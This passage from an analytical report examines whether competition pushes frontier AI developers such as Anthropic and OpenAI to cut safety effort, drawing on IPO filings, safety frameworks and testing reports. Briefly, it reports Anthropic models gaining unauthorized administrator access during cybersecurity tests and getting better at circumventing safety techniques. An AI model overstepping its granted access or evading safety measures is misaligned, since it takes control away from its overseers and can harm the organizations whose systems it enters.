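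A study of a wider range of companies, summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), also found that those under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only for those facing competitive pressure. Customers can punish a careless company more easily when they can buy from another one.

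### Why the results differ

| Case | Source of pressure | Price | Who bears most of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Rivals who may publish first | None | Later researchers | Faster work, lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Nearby garages | Fixed | People who breathe the air | More lenient tests |
| Workplace injuries | Analysts' forecasts | Mostly free | Workers | More injuries |
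| Airlines | Low profits | Fixed until 1978, then free | Passengers, crew and the airline | More accidents |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Nearby hospitals | Negotiated | Patients | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Nearby hospitals | Fixed | Patients | Fewer deaths |

A fixed price isn't enough to protect people, because the garages had one too. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers value. Hospitals improved their care because patients want to survive. Drivers want a certificate and have less reason to care about the exhaust, since other people breathe most of it, so garages competed by being more lenient.

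Competition seems to improve safety when customers want safety for themselves, have some idea who provides it and cannot save money by giving it up. Being able to judge what they are buying is not enough by itself. Drivers know at once whether their car has passed inspection, whereas patients have only a rough idea of which hospital is safer.

A firm that doesn't bear the harm itself needs another reason to prevent it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their own study, reports that profit targets had a weaker effect on injuries in heavily unionized industries, at companies with large government contracts, and in states where injuries raised insurance costs more. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6 percent lower in the unionized industries and 5 percent lower in the states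 with expensive insurance. These reductions are about half the size of the original effect.

### How far frontier AI fits

Competition should improve the kinds of AI safety that customers notice, much as it improved hospital care. A bank, for example, can switch developers if a chatbot gives its clients false figures. When the harm would fall on people other than the customer, developers' incentives are more like those of the garages, and some customers might even prefer a less careful model because it refuses fewer requests.

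AI safety audits could have the same problem as the garages. If developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators, an evaluator that fails a model could lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. Bennett and colleagues use the term "audit shopping" for drivers who seek out lenient garages.

No regulator fixes the price of AI, and the OECD has reported falling prices. In this respect, AI looks more like the English hospitals of the 1990s, which could save money on care that buyers found hard to assess. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital pays for nursing for each patient, while a developer tests a model once and spreads the cost over all its customers. Price competition should therefore threaten tests before release less than safety measures that use computing power on every request, such as monitoring.

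Strangers harmed by AI would also have less leverage than workers, who can join a union, or passengers, who can change airlines. The comparison doesn't extend to the largest risks, because none of these studies covers a disaster that would destroy the responsible firm and its competitors. They therefore provide no evidence on whether fear of such a disaster would restrain developers, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

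Only the protein study includes a reward for being first. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in other fields if competitors agree on which projects are valuable, if coming second means a large loss, and if spending less time lowers quality. Frontier developers seem to meet the first condition, because they are all trying to build more capable general-purpose models. How much they lose by coming second is harder to say, but the biologists hurried to avoid losing about a fifth of their citations, so the loss need not be enormous to make competitors rush.

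The last condition probably holds for testing, since an extra month allows more tests. It may not hold for research on how to control AI if progress depends on occasional breakthroughs. Developers can repair some mistakes more easily than biologists can, because updating a model is usually cheaper than growing new crystals. But some harm is irreversible, and an update cannot recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

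Regulators helped in some of these industries, depending on how they checked. New York audited its garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licenses, yet competition still made the garages more lenient. The stricter limit on incomplete self-checks seems to have worked better because it made cheating difficult. A similar rule for AI would need a test that developers could not easily cheat on, and dangerous behavior in a model is much harder to measure than faults in an exhaust system.

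The effects in all these industries were also fairly small, and researchers could detect them only because failures were common. New York's garages, for example, failed about two million cars in four years. Frontier AI has few developers and no series of catastrophes to count, so a comparable study would have to measure safety effort instead.

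## Company records: money for speed and effort on safety

Hill and Stein could measure how carefully biologists worked because a public archive dates and scores every protein structure. AI has no such archive, but US law required Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, to disclose its finances and main business risks when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. These disclosures provide good evidence on Link 1. The evidence on safety effort, needed for Link 3, is thinner and comes mostly from journalists, outside graders and the developers themselves.

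### What Anthropic could lose by falling behind

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported figures from the investor prospectus that Anthropic updated on November 2. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor guide to the business.

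Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so the company needs to keep growing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing one payment could trigger defaults on other contracts. Losing customers to a better model does more harm to a developer with such large fixed costs.

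Anthropic is far from bankruptcy, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had $131 billion on hand, based on the October version of its prospectus. The share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that boards should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. The figures above allow a rough estimate for Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Suppose a delay left revenue $5.4 billion a quarter lower than planned for a year. Anthropic would lose about $22 billion, or a sixth of the cash it held before the share sale, and could survive that. In the insurance model described earlier,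 firms take less care when poor profits are the main threat to their survival, and for now Anthropic doesn't seem to be in that position. If it hurries, the more likely reasons are fear of losing its place among the leaders and the wish to justify its share price.

The third quarter also suggests how much a developer loses when rivals overtake it. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. It also added less revenue in dollars, so its larger starting base does not fully explain the slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI because users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers therefore seem to respond quickly to changes in which model is best. But Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, and Anthropic did not lose everything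 by coming second, since its revenue still rose by nearly half in three months. The quarter looks more like the market the OECD described, where a valuable lead passes between companies, than one with a single prize.

### What investors pay for

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows. A price this high depends on expected growth, so bad news about a future model could wipe out a great deal of wealth.

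The wider industry is making the same bet. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. Mills argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from this investment and keep improving their models to justify their valuations. The forecast supports the first half of Link 1, that advanced AI is worth a lot of money. It is weaker evidence that being *first* is worth a lot, because much of the money pays for data centers, whose owners can rent them to whichever developer is ahead.

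Anthropic addresses competition more directly in its warnings to investors, where it acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also warns it may be unable to keep its models competitive without enough computing power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making the stronger claim that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

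Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, since investors find it harder to sue over a risk that the company warned them about. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but the difference doesn't measure how dangerous each company is. The warnings also describe what might happen, so a warning that capabilities may outrun safeguards doesn't show that anyone cut a test short. They are still better evidence of what the company believes than a chief executive's speech, because a false statement in a prospectus can be expensive. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. If so, investors were already influencing how Anthropic described itself, though not necessarily how it tested its models.

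### The fall in AI shares in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the heads of rival companies backed the idea. AI-related shares fell the following Monday. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 1 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, reports that the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell by more than 6 percent and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, by 10 percent. It also reports that before the American market opened, Nvidia was down by more than 2 percent, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had slipped only slightly.

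In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argues that this reaction gives executives a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely want to. Martin adds that AI investment may reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year, so a slowdown would also hurt the wider economy.

The pattern of the losses complicates this argument, because the largest falls were mostly among companies that sell chips and equipment, which would lose orders if every developer slowed down. Developers would save money on those orders. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a joint slowdown can raise developers' combined value, while a firm that slows down alone usually falls behind. Investors were reacting to a proposal for the whole industry, so their reaction doesn't show how they would punish a single developer for waiting. SoftBank's fall is the best hint that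 they expected a developer to suffer, but SoftBank also owns most of Arm, a chip designer. Alphabet's small loss is also inconclusive, because most of its revenue comes from advertising.

One day's prices also reflect several pieces of news. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning a few days earlier, and investors may have feared new regulation or an accident as much as a voluntary slowdown. Two months later, investors still paid more than expected for Anthropic.

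### Who could insist on a delay

Investors can put pressure on a company by voting, by selling their shares or by refusing to provide more money. Anthropic has largely prevented ordinary shareholders from using their votes to make it hurry. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

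These arrangements don't guarantee that anyone would insist on waiting, either. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors. One of the seven directors needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Sharma says that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide whether the risk assessment for a release is adequate. The board and the trust must both approve only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other AI systems already pose.

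Share prices can still influence the people who make these decisions, because employees and founders own shares and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may need to raise money again. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a public purpose. Any such discount did not prevent the shares from selling at a high offer price, but nobody knows what they would have sold for without the trust.

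OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, chose to delay going public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 2026 would be a bad time to list "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI felt no pressure to list and had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders. This implies that Altman expects a public listing to make such decisions harder, which supports the claim that investors can push against safety.

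It is less clear that safety caused the delay. Ma recalls that in June, before the September alarm, the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing and that SpaceX's share sale was a major consideration. Shares in SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had jumped and then fallen sharply after listing. Delaying a share sale also doesn't slow model development, and an unlisted company can still owe private investors a return.

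### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Money for computing power matters to Link 3 because capability research, safety research and customers all need the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how to control AI much more capable than people. It publicly pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over the next four years.

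OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

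The pledge covered only 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's computing power was growing fast. If it grew tenfold, the full pledge would amount to just 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI also left unclear how to count the 20 percent and when to deliver it, so a dispute was likely even if both sides meant well.

If Kahn's sources are right, the episode is good evidence that safety research can lose out when chips are scarce, even when a company has publicly promised it a share. It is weaker evidence that competition from rivals was the reason. ChatGPT had brought OpenAI millions of users in a few months, and a company without rivals might have turned down the same requests if it had that many users and too few chips.

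Staff numbers are just as hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought most of those who left had individually given up, which suggests low morale more than a budget cut. The count also left out staff who made existing products safer.

Headcounts have since become a worse measure of effort on safety. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so a team of the same size may now get far more done. But Anthropic also warns that a model with the wrong aims could undermine the work, so an hour of a model's safety research may be worth less than an hour of a careful person's.

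### Shorter tests and late reports

The most direct evidence on testing time is a *Financial Times* article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), which reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers found certain dangerous capabilities only after two months. Criddle spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, and some of them blamed competition for the shorter testing time.

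OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation could explain some of the reduction, since a program can run thousands of tests on a model overnight. This explanation is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, like those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

OpenAI had much closer rivals in 2025 than when it was testing GPT-4, and its testing time fell, so the timing fits Link 3. But the comparison covers one company and two very different models. GPT-4 was a large step beyond anything OpenAI had sold, and its testers had to invent many of their methods. A developer without close rivals might also have tested later models more quickly, though probably not in a few days.

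Some safety reports appeared late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and about three weeks later published its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, since it may have finished them before launch and written them up afterwards. But outsiders couldn't check the tests before launch, when a warning might still have affected it.

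A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. Anthropic says in a report on catastrophic risks that it publishes such a document, which it calls a system card, each time it releases a model. A report can be published on time and still describe rushed tests, so researchers would learn more if developers also published the dates testing began and ended.

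Some developers now limit who can use a model's most dangerous abilities while they release the rest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would release Astra widely but at first offer its strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers. Restricting part of a model lowers the safety tax, because the developer can earn money from most of the product while testing continues. This approach works only if the developer can separate the dangerous abilities from the others, and it does not protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company before release.

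Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then changed the system's settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions. A month of testing in 2026 may therefore provide less reassurance than a month in 2023, and a developer may need to test each new model for longer to be as confident that it is safe.

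### What the safety indexes grade

Writers on AI often cite two publications as evidence of how much effort companies put into safety. One is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against an uncontrolled AI race. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies. The indicators covered six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling highly capable AI. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

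Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D in the area the institute calls "existential safety".

The index mostly measures published policies and experts' opinions of them, rather than time or money spent on safety, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. The grades also can't show the effect of competition, since all eight companies had rivals. The three companies with the best grades were also among the leaders in capability, which matches a prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that weaker competitors take more risks. A simpler explanation is that these three had more money and more public scrutiny, both of which encourage a company to write safety policies.

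Stanford University's *AI Index* compiles statistics on the whole field rather than grading companies. Its 2025 edition reports that the number of harmful incidents in a public database rose by 56 percent in 2024, to 233. This could reflect less care per model, but far more people were also using AI, and journalists were paying more attention to its failures. A more useful finding is that developers usually reported the same standard tests of capability but had no common set of safety tests. Customers and investors could therefore compare models on performance much more easily than on safety, which gives developers a reason to put their money into performance. English hospitals in the 1990s seem to have saved money on quality under the same condition.

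### When safety pays

Competition can also make safety profitable. Anthropic emphasizes safety to attract business customers, as Ortutay notes, and its revenue grew twelvefold in a year. So a developer with a reputation for caution can succeed commercially, though many customers may have bought Claude because it writes good code rather than for Anthropic's caution.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used to answer almost any question, even a dangerous one, and have become much more careful. This change came as competition was growing, contrary to what a simple version of Link 3 predicts. But customers and the press can see whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so this is the kind of safety that competition should improve. Kreps wonders whether the companies will loosen these limits now that customers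 can switch to Chinese models that refuse less.

Refusing to allow some uses of a model can also cost a company money. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The company risked those sales shortly before trying to sell its shares, which is hard to explain if it acts only for profit, although the publicity may have attracted other customers.

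Liability also gives developers a reason to be careful. A company worth $1.5 trillion has much more to lose in court than the small start-ups of a few years ago, and it would have to pay for many accidents that would once have bankrupted a developer. For the worst accidents, the limit that Askell and colleagues identified still applies. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose only risks to investors, so even an honest prospectus will leave out much of the harm to others.

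Anthropic also tells investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore has an interest in its rivals' safety, and a careless developer bears only part of the damage it does to the industry, as in Gan's model.

Absolute spending on safety has very probably grown because the companies have grown. If a developer's total spending rose twelvefold, in line with Anthropic's revenue, and the share going to safety halved, safety spending would still be six times as large. Proponents of Link 3 can accept this and still argue that dangers have grown faster than budgets. Anthropic has also promised a public benefit fund at least 5 percent of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the offer price. That pledge doesn't settle the dispute, because such a fund need not pay for any testing before a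 release.

### The records that researchers would need

No frontier developer publishes an audited safety budget. An auditor would first have to decide which work to count as safety. The auditor could report separately on research into controlling future models, which brings in little revenue in the short term, and on work that improves today's products. Computing power might be easier to audit than money, because engineers already log which projects use which chips.

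Judging a safety budget would also require a benchmark. Nobody knows how much safety effort would be best for society, but a company's own plans provide a more modest standard. If a company schedules eight weeks of tests and stops after five because a rival has announced a launch, it has done less than its own experts thought necessary. Boards could record such changes and the reasons for them, much as Sharma wants them to record who overrides a pause.

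Finding a comparison group is harder, because every frontier developer has rivals. For investor pressure, comparing a listed company with a private one may be a partial substitute. Anthropic is now listed, while OpenAI plans to stay private until at least 2027, and the two have much the same competitors. If Anthropic's testing times fell after November 2026 and OpenAI's did not, investor pressure would be a plausible cause. Two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and neither chose its listing date at random. The comparison also would not measure the effect of rivalry itself, because both companies would still face it.

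## Case reports: decisions made under competitive pressure

Researchers can also study a single decision closely to find what caused it, a method political scientists call process tracing. When a developer seems to have put speed before safety, they can ask whether the people who decided gave rivalry as a reason, ideally in private and before they knew the outcome, whether the decision followed a rival's move or anticipated one, and whether something else would explain it just as well.

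Evidence that rivalry shortened a company's tests is stronger if it would be unlikely to turn up otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers would find a memo about beating a competitor's launch in 40 percent of cases where rivalry shortened the tests and in 5 percent of cases where it didn't. Finding such a memo would raise the odds that rivalry shortened the tests from even to 8 to 1. If chief executives publicly complained about competition in 80 percent of the cases where rivalry shortened the tests and in 60 percent of the others, a complaint would raise even odds only to 4 to 3.

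### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it went further, and would pause if it couldn't put them in place. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

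The promise had an exception from the start. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception by saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

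Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself will keep its existing protections against people seeking chemical or biological weapons, publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a public list of nonbinding safety goals. For the industry, it recommends that developers of more dangerous models make a strong argument that they have not made catastrophic harm significantly more likely. At the higher levels, this would probably require security strong enough to stop most state hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

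The general promise to pause has gone. In its place, Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
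| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries people who warn about a race. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case. It also acknowledges that it often won't know which situation applies. Since the commitments require clear or strong evidence, the company is free to go ahead when it is uncertain.

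The commitments have some logic. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, which is similar to Anthropic's commitment for when it is far ahead. Firms in a stag hunt also need assurance from one another, which the promise to match careful competitors offers. But that promise applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful. If each of five competitors had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be only 59 percent.

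### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic is unusually open in giving rivalry as its main reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This statement is better evidence than a routine complaint about competition, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer and admitting that it would not necessarily pause alone could only hurt that reputation. Still, blaming competitors is convenient for a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise.

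The timing is weaker evidence that rivalry drove the rewrite. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it was not responding to a particular competitor's move. An internal development fits the timing better. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so complying with the old rule may not have taken much more work, but the company was clearly getting close to the stricter parts of its policy.

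In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also blames unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But these results did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

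Some of these other causes are compatible with rivalry as an explanation. Anthropic cites a RAND report that considers the highest level of model security, enough to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible." A monopolist could not reach that level either, but it could wait until someone invented a way to do so. So although Anthropic might one day have to pause because of technical difficulty, rivalry helps explain why it no longer promises to. The political climate is part of Link 4, since Anthropic complains that governments now put competitiveness first. The unclear thresholds, however, would have been a problem even for a company with no rivals.

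A monopolist would also have been reluctant to pause, because it would lose revenue and disappoint its investors, but it could not have claimed that pausing would make the world less safe. Rivalry was therefore probably a large part of the reason for the change, and it gave Anthropic an argument it could make in public. Anthropic weakened a promise about the future. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the rewrite is evidence about what Anthropic was willing to commit to and only indirect evidence that competition reduced its safety effort.

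An earlier change to the policy shows why timing needs checking in every case. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to apply its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed their security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A company running out of time might do this. Anthropic said the dangers at that level came mainly from users getting past a model's safeguards, not from employees stealing the model. The record of changes contains no mention of a competitor.

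### Whether the promise was worth keeping

Williams and Freund set out the case for and against version 3.0 on the blog of GovAI, a research organization. They began with a rather negative view of it and ended with a more positive one.

Anthropic's promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release will draw less attention. Other companies copied Anthropic's framework and may now copy its retreat without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really believes only joint action can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation than it has.

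Defenders of Anthropic's rewritten rules argue that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and used its exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own model added. The old rules also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on similar grounds, though he accepts that its biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. Some critics say the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

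Much of this dispute depends on whether a developer would ever honor such a promise. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic unlikely to pause in any case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model "as required by" its own framework. This is evidence against assuming that every company would break its word.

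### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has not restored the old promise. Since version 3.1, in April, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, because it was always free to pause. The statement doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, so it gives outsiders little more to hold the company to.

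Version 3.2 slightly strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 narrowed access to the full risk reports within Anthropic from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic says it did this because some of the contents are too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

A more technical change redefines "highly capable" models, the only ones that two of the three competitor commitments cover. In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration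 likely. The doubling condition is not met if automation only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, and that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway acceleration. The change also means that AI could greatly speed up research without triggering the commitments to delay.

Anthropic has done some of what it offered in exchange for the old promise. It published another *Risk Report* in August 2026. In October, almost three months early, it met a goal for finding ways around its own safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In November, just before its share sale, it activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. The Future of Life Institute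 meanwhile condemned the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

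Like the exception in Anthropic's 2024 policy, the clause lets OpenAI lower requirements that start high, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic starts from lower requirements and may raise them. The conditions should stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but would not necessarily keep it far above that level. If its safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective.

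The condition about overall risk would therefore have to provide most of the protection, and how well it does so depends on the danger. A criminal who can already get help from a careless company's model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. That argument fails for models that might act against their developers' wishes. If two such models each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent.

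The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI expected a competitor's carelessness to put pressure on its own standards, but not that the pressure has lowered them. Since then, OpenAI has applied the framework to its Astra model by adding safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In late September it was still working on rules for training. None of these announcements shows that OpenAI has used the competitor clause or decided to remove it.

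### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, for a long time the main model in ChatGPT, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush tests, which took about a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference.

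If both reports are right, this is one of the clearest cases of a company shortening safety tests because of a competitor's schedule. The company set its launch for the day before Google's conference, and people inside it gave rivalry as the reason. Without rivals, it would have had no reason to choose that date, though it might still have chosen an inconvenient one. The company stood to gain a few days of attention, which fits the finding that biologists rushed for fairly modest rewards.

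The reports' main weakness is that they rely on unnamed people whose accounts outsiders cannot check. The reports also do not show that the week was too short for the tests OpenAI had planned. The company's safety report, published that August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, which was low enough for release under its rules at the time.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and squeezed months of planned tests into a week, and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. The launch date is a matter of record, but it is the parents' allegation that Altman overruled staff and that better testing would have prevented the death. The lawsuit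 could eventually force OpenAI to hand over internal emails that show why it chose that date.

### The update that flattered users

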